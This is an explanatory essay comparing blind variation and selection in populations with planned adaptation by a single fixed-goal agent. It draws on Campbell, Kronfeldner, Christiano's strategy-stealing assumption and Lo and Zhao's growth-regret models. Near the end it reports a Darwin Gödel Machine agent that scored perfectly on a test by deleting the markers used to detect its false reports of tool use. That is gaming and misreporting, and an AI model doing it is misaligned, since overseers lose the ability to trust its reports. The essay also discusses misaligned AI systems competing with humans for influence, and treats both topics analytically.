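# Blind variation across a population versus planned adaptation by an agent with a fixed goal

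## The two ways of adapting and the dispute over which wins

Adaptation is the process by which an organism, a person or an organisation comes to do better in its surroundings. Someone can adapt by planning, which means working out what the new conditions require and changing course. A population can also adapt without a plan, when its members behave in different ways and those whose behaviour happens to suit the conditions prosper and multiply while the rest dwindle. Biologists explain the fit between living things and their environments by this unplanned process, and since the 1960s psychologists and philosophers have argued over how much of human invention works the same way. More recently, people who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have argued over whether agents who care about one thing can keep pace with rivals who care about something else, or whose aims shift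 with whatever succeeds.

The two ways of adapting can be compared in a hypothetical river delta where the sea has begun to push salt into the soil. One estate, run by a single manager, owns half of the farmland, and four hundred households own the other half.

The manager wants the people of the delta to have enough to eat. She wants this for its own sake, so it is her *final goal*. Growing rice is only her strategy. When the salt appears, she studies soil surveys, works out how far the salt will travel, and switches to barley, which tolerates it better. She is using *foresight*, which means judging an action with a model of the world before trying it. She is a *fixed-goal agent* because her goal stays the same, and her willingness to replace rice with anything else that will feed people is *instrumental flexibility*.

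Nobody plans for the households. Each sows seed from its own last harvest, and children farm roughly as their parents did. Families mix up their sacks and misremember advice, so their fields come to differ. These differences are *variation*. By luck, a few fields hold a strain of rice that tolerates salt. The families who own them harvest more, buy their neighbours' land and raise children who sow the same strain, while families with failing crops sell their land and leave. This process is *selection*, in which some variants come to make up more of a population because they survive better, copy themselves faster or gain resources faster.

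The households' goals change as well. In a few families, for reasons of marriage and local prestige, owning cattle comes to matter more than growing food. Cattle do well on salt pasture, so these families prosper and their taste spreads with them. Nobody decided that cattle should matter more. Unintended change of this kind between generations, in what agents do and in what they want, is *drift*, and the households are a *drifting population*. (Biologists use "drift" more narrowly, for changes in the make-up of a population that come from chance and not from selection.)

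Twenty years later, both halves of the delta may be green again. The manager's estate still grows food for the people who live there. The households' half may have become cattle country that sells its beef abroad, in which case the households have adapted very well but no longer pursue the aim most of them began with. Whether they have done better than the manager depends on the measure. One measure is the *growth rate*, the average logarithm of the factor by which a lineage or a stock of resources multiplies per period. (Taking the logarithm means that a year of doubling followed by a year of halving counts as no growth.) Another is how fully the original final goal has been achieved. A population whose goals drift can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and arguments about which way of adapting "wins" go wrong when they switch between the two.

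The manager also had the advantage of knowing that salt was the problem. Under *deep uncertainty*, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or which model of the world is right. A manager who has never heard of the coming blight cannot compare crops by their resistance to it. The households never made such comparisons, so they lose nothing when the comparisons become impossible. This intuition favours drift, but it needs testing, because all four hundred households may be sowing rice that the blight kills, and a manager who admits her ignorance can sow forty different crops.

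### What "blind" means

The variation among the households is blind, and much of the comparison depends on what "blind" means. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the word a technical term in a 1960 article on creative thought. He reprinted the core of that article in his last essay, published posthumously in the journal Evolution and Cognition (1997).

Campbell starts from the enormous gain in knowledge of the environment between some virus-like ancestor and a modern physicist. If every step had been a wise anticipation, he argues, each would only have used knowledge that the lineage already had, and there would have been no gain. Real gains must therefore have come from explorations "going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience", and in this sense they were blind. The explorations that succeeded were as blind at the outset as those that failed, and the difference lay in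 the environment they met. The process needs, he says, a mechanism that introduces variation, a consistent process of selection, and a mechanism that preserves and reproduces the selected variations.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends partly on how a gain is defined. If knowledge counts as new only when nobody could have foreseen it, then new knowledge is unforeseeable by definition. The trials that produced it could still have been guided. A hunch that is right one time in four still has to be tested, and it is much better than one that is right one time in a thousand.

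Campbell never precisely defined "blind". The psychologist Simonton, who has spent decades defending Campbell's theory, complains in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that Campbell offered examples and a few criteria instead of a definition, and later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified". The philosopher Kronfeldner shows how much trouble this caused in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited* (2009). She finds that "blind" can mean that variation is undirected, random or unjustified.

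*Undirected* is the biologists' meaning. A new variant is undirected if the chance of its appearing does not depend on whether it would be useful. Kronfeldner borrows a formal test from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let P(A→a) be the probability that something of type A changes into type a, let P(a→A) be the probability of the reverse change, and let w stand for fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing. Variation is directed if

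P(A→a) > P(a→A), and this is so *because* w(a) > w(A).

Variation is directed only if it favors useful changes because they are useful. Suppose that each year 3 in 100 fields of ordinary rice switch to the salt-tolerant strain, and only 1 in 100 switch the other way. This imbalance favors the useful strain, but it is still undirected if it arises because the tolerant grain is smaller and slips more easily into other people's sacks. It would be directed if families were taking special care of that grain because their fields were salty. Removing the salt would end the imbalance only in the second case.

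*Random* variation, in Kronfeldner's usage, means that all variants are equally likely. Evolution does not meet this stronger condition, because some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light or chemicals can raise the rate. *Unjustified* variation is a much weaker condition, meaning only that we do not know in advance whether a variant is worthwhile. Kronfeldner pictures a scale of coupling between whatever produces variants and whatever selects them. Undirected variation is at exactly zero, and unjustified variation covers everything below 100 per cent, the point at which every new variant would succeed and selection would eliminate none.

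For comparing planners with populations, a useful definition of *blind variation*, close to the biologists', is the production of new variants without guidance from information about which will succeed. Under the weak definition, the estate manager would also be blind whenever she was less than certain, and there would be no contrast between her and the households. If blindness required all variants to be equally likely, the households would not qualify, because habit makes some crops far likelier than others.

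Simonton would object that this treats blindness too much as all-or-nothing. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: the initial probability p that it comes to mind, its eventual usefulness u, and v, how much the person knew of that usefulness beforehand. The closer v is to zero, the blinder the idea. A creative idea has to be original, useful and surprising, so Simonton defines its creativity as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). He defines its "sightedness" as p × u × v. With p = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0.5, both come to 0.25, and he concludes that an idea can be equally guided and blind. Kronfeldner, criticising his earlier work, had argued that guidance comes in degrees but its absence does not.

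They differ little in substance. Both accept that existing knowledge shapes most new ideas without guaranteeing that they will work, and Kronfeldner herself says the dispute is mostly about whether to describe these facts in Darwinian terms. The amount of steering does affect the contest in the delta. Unlike the households, the manager has some, and how much she has depends on how good her models are.

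Campbell thought that every shortcut past blind trial, such as eyesight or a rule of thumb, stored knowledge gained earlier through blind trial. In *The Principle of Blind Variation*, the cyberneticist Heylighen (1991) makes this a postulate covering all variation with a bias towards success. He argues that it is the simpler assumption, because the alternative requires a further source of foreknowledge, such as design by God. Even if he is right about the origin of foresight, that does not settle which way of adapting does better now, because an agent can use what earlier blind trials found without repeating them.

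### Three hard cases

Suppose the manager cannot decide what to plant, so she writes the names of twelve crops on slips of paper and draws one at random. The draw is blind among those twelve, but the list is not, because she left off every crop she knew would die in a wet delta. She kept those crops off the list using the same knowledge that she would later have used to reject them. This is the partial coupling that Kronfeldner describes. Agents who deliberately choose at random usually do the same, drawing blindly from a set they have already narrowed by foresight.

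How far the manager can trim the set depends on what she knows about it. Simonton separates elimination, in which one knows that at least one candidate will work, from exploration, in which one does not know whether any will. James Watson, fitting together cardboard pieces of the DNA puzzle, would be a case of elimination. In Simonton's telling, he knew that one of four available pairings of the bases had to be right, so each trial began with v at about 0.25. If the manager knows that one of her twelve crops will grow, each slip has a v of about 0.08. Without that assurance v is zero, as it is under deep uncertainty. An agent with a fixed goal can also produce blind variation on purpose, as the manager did when she judged her own ranking of the crops worthless and chose to draw lots instead.

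In the second case, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce likely continuations, proposes edits to another program, and a set of tests determines which edits are kept. Campbell discussed a forerunner of this arrangement, Herbert Simon's *Logic Theorist*, which searched for proofs in logic. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), a blog post on how to read Campbell, quotes his remarks. One of Simon's rules kept any transformation that made a proposition more similar to the desired result and discarded the rest. Campbell held that such a rule applies a partial truth someone already had, and that new discoveries must still come from "a blind generation of alternatives". The post replies to a friend, Bruce Neilson, who took Campbell to mean that the rule itself was blind because it might fail. The post's reading is better, because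 Campbell explicitly distinguishes applying old knowledge from searching blindly within the space that knowledge leaves open.

Much the same division applies to the language model. Its proposed edits are steered, in that they run and pass the tests far more often than random changes of characters do, because code that worked was common in its training data. If the developer gives it the error message from the last failed test, the edits are steered more tightly, because information about the test that the next edit must pass now affects which edit appears. The choice among edits that the model rates as equally plausible remains blind when only one of them will work.

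Kronfeldner, however, distinguishes coupling, which is an effect of the present selective environment, from constraints left by past selection. A bird's half-formed wing rules out an arm in the same place, whether or not an arm would now be useful. Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where guesses come from*, defend the comparison between ideas and evolution on similar grounds, likening the rules of thumb that direct our guesses to biological preadaptations, existing structures from which complex organs later develop. A model's training could act as either coupling or constraint. It gives the model information about what will succeed on a program much like those it learned from, but if the program is unlike any of them, the same training pulls the model's proposals towards the familiar and may not improve their chances. Whether old knowledge guides the search or only narrows it depends on how closely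 the new conditions resemble the old, which nobody can say under deep uncertainty.

A founder can also succeed with a bad idea that she is sure of. Suppose she opens cafés without chairs because she is convinced that customers hate sitting down. They don't, but without chairs she needs so little floor space that she can undercut every rival on price, and her chain spreads. She felt that she was using foresight, but by Sober's test she was not, at least in the respect that mattered, because she would have had the same idea with the same confidence in a world where it was going to fail. Simonton calls this a lucky guess, meaning an idea that comes readily to mind and proves highly useful, though its author had no real knowledge that it would. He adds that anyone who leaves prior knowledge out of the description cannot tell a lucky guess from expertise.

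So neither confidence nor success is evidence that a founder is steering. An industry full of founders with detailed business plans may be producing blind variation if their theories are wrong in different ways. It may equally be producing something better, because even our café owner presumably knew how to read a lease, and that knowledge raised her odds of success. How often human plans contain real foresight is an empirical question.

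### Whether a patient planner can copy the winner

The dispute begins with the observation that some goals compete better than others. A family that prizes herds puts its surplus into more cattle. The manager gives her surplus away, since uneaten barley does nothing for her goal. Other things being equal, the herders will own more of the delta each year, whether or not anybody thinks this is good.

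The reply is that a sensible planner need not give anything away yet. She can watch the herders, buy cattle herself, reinvest every profit while the competition lasts, and turn the herds into food afterwards. She would then compete exactly as well as they do and still have her original goal at the end. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2019), named the general form of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, which concerns a contest between humans and AI systems that do not share human aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Put more generally, agents with one set of goals can gain as much influence as agents with another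 by copying what the others do.

paulfchristiano supports this with a symmetry argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose that AI systems with alien goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as large a share as the AI systems. If each group gathers influence as effectively as the AI systems do, each should end up with as much influence as they have, and the humans together should end up with 99 per cent. The argument does not depend on what goals anyone has. He points out that an AI that serves its owners can make money by following the same plan as one that does not, and pay the proceeds into a different account.

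The name recalls an older argument about games. In certain symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player provably has no winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof is elegant but a slightly worrying model for real life, because it only needs the strategy to exist and doesn't show what it is. A manager who wants to copy the herders has to know what they are doing and which part of it is making them rich.

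The other side replies that copying has drawbacks, some of which affect only an agent who means to keep her goal. She has to check that the people who will run the estate after her still want what she wants, an effort the herders never make. She also copies only what she can see to be useful. If the successful families owe their fortune to some detail of how they rotate pasture that neither they nor she has noticed, she will buy the cattle but miss that detail. The families' children pick it up without understanding it, by growing up on the farm.

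Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such proposals, made a version of this point in the comments on paulfchristiano's post. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, he wrote, such as failing to understand, and therefore to steal, a complex or subtle strategy. He worried especially about AI systems that defer to their users' immediate wishes, because they would inherit the users' errors. The reply was that users would ask the AI for something broader than a particular business plan. They would want it to acquire influence that stayed under their control, and it would judge what was useful for that purpose using everything a rival AI knows. That answers the worry only when an agent's adviser can understand a strategy that the agent cannot.

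Christiano had himself listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail, and the one he thought most important was that people might learn to build powerful AI without learning to give it their own goals. Others concern:

- threats that a cautious majority cannot copy, as when a small faction offers to wreck everything unless it gets half;
- values that are easier to spread by persuasion than their rivals;
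- groups whose aims are so explicit that they can strike bargains with one another more cheaply;
- agents who simply care about more than the future.

If an AI with 1 per cent of resources devotes all of them to future influence and humans devote a tenth of theirs, the AI invests 1 unit against the humans' 9.9, and its share rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Christiano rounds this to 10 per cent and calls it a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics.

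One entry on his list bears directly on drift. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to act on them, because each generation grew up with its own values. paulfchristiano calls this the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed historically. He does not worry much about it, partly because he feels that people who are themselves the product of many such handovers should be willing to make the next one. A noble who thought later generations would be wiser, and should get what they wanted, only needed to wait and keep them from doing anything rash. This attitude is reasonable, but it gives up the fixed goal or replaces it with a looser one, so it does not show that an agent who insists on the original goal can compete.

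Agents may also differ in what they are willing to do. A rival that lies and steals can use strategies that an honest agent refuses to copy, and some effective methods involve so much suffering that using them would defeat the purpose of winning. People must protect frail human bodies, while machines may not have to. Some agents do not mind if their successors want different things, so they save the resources that others use to prevent this. Others move faster because they never stop to reflect, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. The extreme case is an agent that wants only to grow and consume, like a swarm of locusts. It will destroy a whole field to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wants to use the field cannot copy the swarm without losing what they were competing for, and cannot bargain with it to stop, because consuming fields is what it wants.

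Christiano himself concluded that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough for people to act as if it were, and then study the exceptions. He added that a large majority need not copy a dangerous minority, because it can stop it. Both points seem fair for the contest he had in mind, in which the planners start with nearly everything. They apply less well to a planner who starts as one among many. Some strategies depend on working with people who share one's values, and by his account a majority can copy these from a minority but not the other way round. If the delta has four hundred families of herders and one manager who cares about feeding people, she can copy their cattle and their accounts but not the help they get from each other.

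### Three differences in one comparison

The manager is a single actor who uses foresight to devise new strategies for a fixed final goal, while the households are many actors whose strategies arise from blind variation and whose final goals change. People in the dispute tend to treat these differences as one. If the households do better, any of the differences could be the reason, alone or with the others. Imagining farms that mix these features helps separate their effects.

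| Who is farming | How new strategies arise | Who decides what to keep | Final goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager, switching to barley | Foresight | One actor | Fixed |
| The manager, sowing 400 plots by lot | Blind variation | One actor | Fixed |
| Households whose seed varies but who all go on wanting to feed the delta | Blind variation | Many actors | Fixed |
| Households whose seed and wishes both change | Blind variation | Many actors | Changing |
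| Households that study soil surveys while their children come to want other things | Foresight | Many actors | Changing |

The two kinds of household that rely on chance differ only in whether their goals change, so if the ones with changing goals do better, the change of goals helped. Changing goals might help because a family that had come to love cattle would try things that no family bent on growing food would think worth trying. The manager who sows by lot differs from the households with a steady goal only in being one actor. She has as many trials under way as they have, but she alone decides which plots to extend, so a single mistake about what a good plot looks like affects all four hundred. Among the households, each decides for itself, or failing plots are abandoned when a household goes bankrupt.

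The manager's lottery already has most of what people admire in evolution. She can try methods she does not understand, see which plots survive the salt, and double the land given to whatever worked, all without changing her goal. If this works as well as the households' way and takes no more resources, then the households' success supports using blind variation and large numbers, which she can do too, but not letting goals drift. A drifting population has an advantage of its own only if changing goals adds something that changing strategies cannot, or if a single agent who tries to imitate blind variation and many independent actors does so poorly.

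## How fast each adapts when the planner's target is right and when it is wrong

When conditions in the delta change, the manager should adapt sooner than the households. She can switch crops once she has worked out what to sow, while the households have to wait for the right families to multiply. How much sooner she adapts depends on how rare those families are at the start and whether she has chosen the right crop. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model simple enough to quantify both effects. It compares a population that changes by selection alone with one whose members also learn, and with one whose members also search among deliberate trials.

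### What it costs to behave wrongly

Suppose that every year in the delta is either dry or wet. Barley succeeds only in dry years and rice only in wet ones. Each seed of the crop that succeeds yields m seeds for the next sowing, and the other crop yields nothing. The chance of a dry year is p for everybody, and one year's weather has no bearing on the next. A family and its descendants, or *lineage*, sow a fraction f of their seed as barley and the rest as rice. (Lo and Zhao write of individuals who choose between two actions and leave offspring, but the arithmetic is the same.)

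In a dry year the lineage's stock of seed multiplies by mf, and in a wet year by m(1 − f). Its growth rate is therefore

I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Long-run growth is highest when f, the share of barley a lineage sows, equals p, the chance of a dry year. If six years in ten are dry, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run sows 60 per cent barley, even though barley is the better bet in any single year. A lineage that sowed only barley would have no seed left after the first wet year.

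This set-up comes from Brennan and Lo's *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (2012). They simulated the same trap with animals that nest either in a valley, which floods when it rains, or on a plateau, which bakes in the sun. Three seasons in four were sunny, and each lineage began with ten members. The lineage that always chose the valley grew to almost 16 million in thirteen generations and went extinct in the fourteenth, when it rained. The lineage that chose the valley three times in four had about 174 million members by the twenty-fifth generation.

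The cost of any other mixture is the growth rate at the best f minus the growth rate at the actual one. Lo and Zhao call it growth regret; "loss" will do here:

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This expression is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between two sets of probabilities. It also measures what a gambler loses by betting on the wrong odds. Near the optimum it is approximately (f − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss, and a planner who is nearly right loses very little.

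Suppose the climate changes once, permanently, and the chance of a dry year rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Families who keep sowing 40 per cent barley lose 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6), or about 0.081, per generation. Lo and Zhao call this starting loss Δ. Every eight or nine generations, a typical family that keeps the old mixture halves in size relative to one that sows the right mixture.

A whole population's loss depends only on its average mixture. The total harvest is the same whether every family sows half barley, or half the families sow 40 per cent barley and the other half 60. So a population can improve either because families change the mixture they sow or because the families who sow the right mixture come to own more of the seed.

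### Waiting for the right families to multiply

Under selection alone, which Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, no family changes the share of barley it sows. When the climate shifts, a fraction q₀ of the seed already belongs to the fit families, who happen to sow 60 per cent barley, while everyone else sows 40 per cent. The ratio of the fit families' seed to everyone else's is multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, in each dry year and by two thirds in each wet year. Dry years are now more common, so the logarithm of this ratio rises by an average of Δ per generation.

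Lo and Zhao prove that once the fit families are common, the loss shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2Δ per generation, where Δ is the fit families' advantage in growth. The 2 appears because the loss scales with the square of the error. They also prove that when the fit families' starting share, q₀, is very small, they take about log(1/q₀)/Δ generations to become common. This wait, which they call the seed penalty, has no upper limit because q₀ can be arbitrarily small.

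In Lo and Zhao's main example, the fit families start with 1 seed in 10,000, so the rarity delay is log(10,000)/0.081, or about 114 generations. They find by simulation that cutting the loss to 1 per cent of its starting value takes about 145 generations, and a direct calculation gives the same figure. The loss falls that far when the fit families have about 90 per cent of the seed. The ratio of their seed to the rest starts at about 1 to 10,000, and is multiplied by 1.5 in each dry year and by two thirds in each wet year. They therefore reach 90 per cent once there have been 29 more dry years than wet. A hundred years bring on average 60 dry and 40 wet, a surplus of 20, so a surplus of 29 takes about 145 years.

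The fit families therefore account for less than half the seed for more than three quarters of that time. For most of that period, the population would appear not to be adapting at all. Each further tenfold reduction in the fit families' starting share adds 28 generations.

Biologists have long known that the number of deaths selection needs to replace one gene variant with a better one grows with the logarithm of the better variant's initial rarity. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) returns to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's 1957 calculation of this number. In organisms with a single copy of each gene, it is about −ln(p₀) times the population size, where p₀ is the better variant's starting share, and it hardly depends on the size of the variant's advantage. If the variant starts at 1 in 10,000, selection requires 9.2 times as many deaths as there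 are individuals alive at any moment.

Nei and Felsenstein later turned this into a speed limit. If each adult produces k young from which selection can choose, one replacement cannot follow another more often than every −ln(p₀)/ln(k) generations. Haldane had guessed that at most a tenth of deaths could do selective work. That corresponds to k = 1.1 and gives a spacing of 97 generations. The guess seems to have been far too low. Matheson and colleagues checked it against records of 517 genotypes of thale cress grown in eight sets of conditions, and in every set a much higher proportion of deaths contributed to adaptation. With k = 2, for instance, the spacing drops to about 13. So a fertile population can pay for rarity quickly, although it still has to pay. (These figures concern the gap between successive replacements, whereas the 145 generations are the length of a single one.)

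### What learning and search add

Lo and Zhao's other two mechanisms keep selection going but let the unfit families change their ways. In what they call Lamarckian evolution, each generation learns a little and passes on what it has learned. Every generation closes a fixed fraction λ of the distance between its present mixture and the best one:

f(next) = f + λ(0.6 − f).

The loss then shrinks at a rate of −2 log(1 − λ), whatever share the fit families began with, even if it was zero. With λ = 0.1, the distance falls to about a tenth in 22 generations (0.9²² ≈ 0.1), and the loss to about a hundredth.

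The third mechanism, agent-directed evolution, is the nearest thing in the model to the manager. Each generation she makes n trial versions of her present practice. Each trial closes some random fraction of the remaining distance, anywhere from nothing up to a maximum ρ. An *evaluator*, meaning whatever scores variants for a planner before the world has delivered its own verdict, picks out the trial nearest to the best mixture. She adopts it and then learns as before. If U is the largest of her n random draws between 0 and 1, the distance left after one generation is (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) times what it was. The loss therefore shrinks at a rate of

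−2 log(1 − λ) + 2G,

where G is the average value of −log(1 − ρU). With one trial per generation and ρ = 0.5, a trial closes a quarter of the distance on average and the long-run rate is 0.82, compared with 0.21 for learning and 0.16 for selection alone.

Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories with these values. The table gives the average number of generations each mechanism needed.

| Loss remaining, as a share of the starting loss | Selection alone | Inherited learning | Search, 1 trial | Search, 10 trials |
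|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 130 | 15 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Each extra trial helps, but by less than the one before. If a single trial can close almost all of the distance (ρ = 1), G equals 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows without limit. If a trial can close at most a fraction ρ < 1 of the distance, G cannot exceed −log(1 − ρ), however many trials there are. In the example, going from one trial to twenty reduces the number of generations only from 6.2 to about 3.7.

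Lo and Zhao penalize each generation of learning by one unit and each trial by a further c, then find the number of trials that minimizes the total penalty. With c = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, this number falls as each trial can close less of the distance to the target. It is nine when a trial can close the whole distance, five when it can close at most half, and three when it can close at most a fifth. If a trial can close no more than half a per cent, the planner does best not to search.

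In the long run, learning is faster than selection only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 0.078 here. The example's λ of 0.1 is not much higher. With λ = 0.01, inherited learning takes 223 generations to cut the loss to 1 per cent, much longer than selection takes, even though selection is slow at first while the better variant is rare.

An agent-based simulation, *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023), supports the same conclusion. Populations that relied on selection alone reached high fitness first when learning took a lot of resources, but populations that inherited what their parents had learned got there first when it took few. Populations whose members learned but could not pass on what they had learned came in between.

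That simulation penalized learners for learning, whereas in Lo and Zhao's comparison of speeds the manager's trials never reduce her harvest. This slightly overstates how well she does. If her surveys and trial plots used half of one per cent of the harvest every generation, her growth would be about 0.005 lower for as long as she continued them. She could stop once she reached her target, if she knew she had reached it.

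### Where the planner's lead comes from

In the long run, learning is only about 1.3 times as fast as selection in this example, even though it cuts the time from 145 generations to 22. Most of that difference comes from the rarity delay. If the fit families had owned half the seed when the climate changed, selection alone would have brought the loss down to the same level in 30 generations.

The learners avoid the delay because Lo and Zhao assume that learning moves them towards the right mixture. Similarly, the manager's evaluator can tell which of her trials is closest to it. Lo and Zhao rightly note that the manager herself need not know the right mixture, but someone must. If only the weather reveals the chance of a dry year, nobody can tell whether a 50 or a 60 per cent mixture is better without watching many seasons.

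Without such help, a manager may adapt no faster than the households. The rule by which selection changes the families' shares is the same as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief as evidence comes in, if the fit families' share is read as a degree of belief. A manager might be certain that the chance of a dry year is either 0.4 or 0.6, and give the second possibility odds of 1 in 10,000. If she learns only by watching the weather, and each year sows barley in proportion to her current estimate of the chance of a dry year, her estate will contain exactly the same mixture as the households' fields every year. She will also take the same 145 generations to adapt, because her low initial belief in the correct value slows her as much as the scarcity of fit families slows the households.

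Planning alone therefore does not make adaptation faster. The manager adapts faster if she has evidence that the households' deaths and harvests do not supply, such as tide records or a neighbour's results, or if she initially thought a new climate more likely. If she started at even odds, she would need only 30 generations. Both advantages are realistic, but she would not have them under deep uncertainty.

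### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Suppose next that the evaluator uses the wrong figure for the best mixture. It scores trials by how close they come to that figure, so the manager learns to move towards it. The weather does not change, so the families with the best mixture still grow fastest.

Lo and Zhao prove that the manager approaches the wrong target exactly as fast as she would have approached the right one, and that extra trials still speed her up. Her scores from the evaluator keep improving, but her real loss settles above zero at R(target), the loss from sowing the target mixture in the actual climate. The population she belongs to does recover, at a rate of 2R(target), because the fit families outgrow her. This doesn't correct the manager, whose share of the delta becomes negligible.

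The worse the target, the faster selection removes whoever follows it, so a target that is only slightly wrong can persist for a very long time. The table below shows this for two wrong targets and for a manager who never changes, again with a true optimum of 0.60 and fit families starting at 1 in 10,000.

| Share of barley | Loss per generation | Generations in which it halves in size relative to the fit families | Rarity delay before the fit families take over |
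|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (slightly wrong target) | 0.005 | 136 | about 1,800 |
| 0.40 (never changes) | 0.081 | 8.5 | about 114 |
| 0.30 (badly wrong target) | 0.19 | 3.6 | about 48 |

With a target of 0.55, correction is about 16 times slower than under selection alone, but the manager still removes 94 per cent of her original loss within a few generations. With a target of 0.30, her score improves every year, but her loss ends up more than double what it would have been if she had done nothing.

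Planning is worse than not changing only when the target is fairly bad. Any target between 0.40 and about 0.78 leaves the manager better off than before, so she can be quite wrong about where to stop as long as she moves in the right direction and does not overshoot by too much. If she has no idea of the direction, her odds are worse, because that band covers only 38 per cent of the possible mixtures.

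The relevant comparison for the contest in the delta is between a manager who follows a slightly wrong target on her own land and households who adapt by selection on theirs. If she aims at 0.55, she does better for about 130 generations. By then the fit families own three quarters of the households' seed, and the households' average mixture passes 0.55. The households grow faster than she does from then on, but they start from far behind.

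How long that takes depends on how far the households and the manager each fall behind an ideal population. The fit families were there from the beginning, growing at the best possible rate, so their starting share limits the households' total shortfall to a factor of 10,000, or 9.2 on the logarithmic scale. The manager's shortfall grows without limit, by 0.005 every generation, and reaches 9.2 after roughly 1,800 generations.

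For rice farmers who sow once a year, 1,800 generations take 1,800 years, but for computer programs that an AI system rewrites and tests several times an hour, they take a few weeks. A slightly wrong target is harmless if the planner has a short horizon or finds the mistake in time, but fatal if she competes indefinitely without finding it. The manager in Lo and Zhao's model has no way to notice that her harvests are poorer than her scores, although a real manager could measure her harvests.

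Their examples come from AI, and the two most relevant here differ in how good the evaluator was. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had spent some 88 hours on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and had shown that the solution can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. Translating the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the statement it is given, so more search could only help.

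In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One test checked whether agents reported using tools they had not used. A descendant agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect these false reports, without fixing the underlying fault. More search would have found such a trick sooner.

The model defines the best mixture as the one that makes a lineage grow fastest, so selection always favours the right mixture. This makes it difficult to read the results as a warning about people's intentions, as Lo and Zhao do, because the manager wants to feed people. If the mixture that feeds the most people is not the one that multiplies seed fastest, an evaluator that ranks it higher is not mistaken, and when the manager loses her land through selection, this corrects no error from her point of view.

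*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, models such a case. AI systems that help humans give up resources they could have used to copy themselves. Selection favours some helpfulness only if people restore the helpful systems first after a breakdown, and only while the systems still need people to restore them. People can also impose helpful behaviour by deciding which systems may be deployed, but helpfulness gradually erodes if those controls end and nothing else rewards it. Selection then moves the systems away from a target that was right for the humans who set it. The wrong-target theorem is therefore a reason to trust selection over an evaluator only when growth is the goal or a good proxy for it.

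### What the model leaves out

Lo and Zhao follow shares of a large population, so nothing in their model dies out by accident, which favours the households. If a successful seed yields only two more (m = 2), the stock at 40 per cent barley shrinks by about 6 per cent per generation, while the fit families' stock grows by about 2 per cent. Over the 114 generations of the rarity delay, with average weather, a million seeds would fall to around two thousand before the total began to recover. The manager would reach a sustainable mixture within a few generations and lose little seed.

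*The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) models this race between adaptation and extinction. In the model, a single individual of a type that could save a shrinking population has a probability of about 2(s − r) of founding a lasting line, where s is the new type's advantage over the old one and r is the rate at which the old type declines. With s = 0.02 and r = 0.01, that is 2 per cent. Most such lines die out by chance while they are still small. Slow adaptation can therefore be fatal to a small or infertile population, and the 145 generations are better read as the time taken by the populations that survive.

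A more serious omission for the comparison with blind variation is that the model has no mutation, as Lo and Zhao say in a footnote. No new type ever appears among the households. The 145 generations measure how fast selection sorts types that already exist, and they say nothing about how well blind variation produces new ones. This cuts both ways. The households get a great deal for free, namely some families who sow exactly the right mixture for a climate that has not yet arrived. On the other hand, if there are no such families the model condemns the households to wait for ever, when in reality their muddled seed sacks would sooner or later produce one. (What happens when neither side has the right type to begin with is the subject of a later section.)

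Orr and Unckless show how large the omission can be. Types already present are more likely than new mutants to save a population only if their starting share is greater than u/r, where u is the rate at which the helpful mutation arises and r is the rate at which the old type declines. In one set of their simulations, u was one in a million and the old type declined by a third of a per cent per generation, so the threshold was 3 in 10,000. The share in Lo and Zhao's example, 1 in 10,000, would be below that, so new mutants would be more likely to save the population. If the population shrank twenty times as fast, existing types would matter more because new mutants would have less time to arise.

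The manager is also given an advantage, because all her trials move towards her target and chance decides only how far. Trials that were blind in the sense defined earlier would often go the wrong way. With only two crops, the advantage is small, because half of all blind trials increase the share of barley. If she made ten blind trials and kept her old practice whenever none beat it, she would usually have about five good ones to choose from. Adaptation takes 4.1 generations with five good trials and 3.9 with ten. She could therefore adapt almost as fast without knowing which way to go, as long as the evaluator is reliable.

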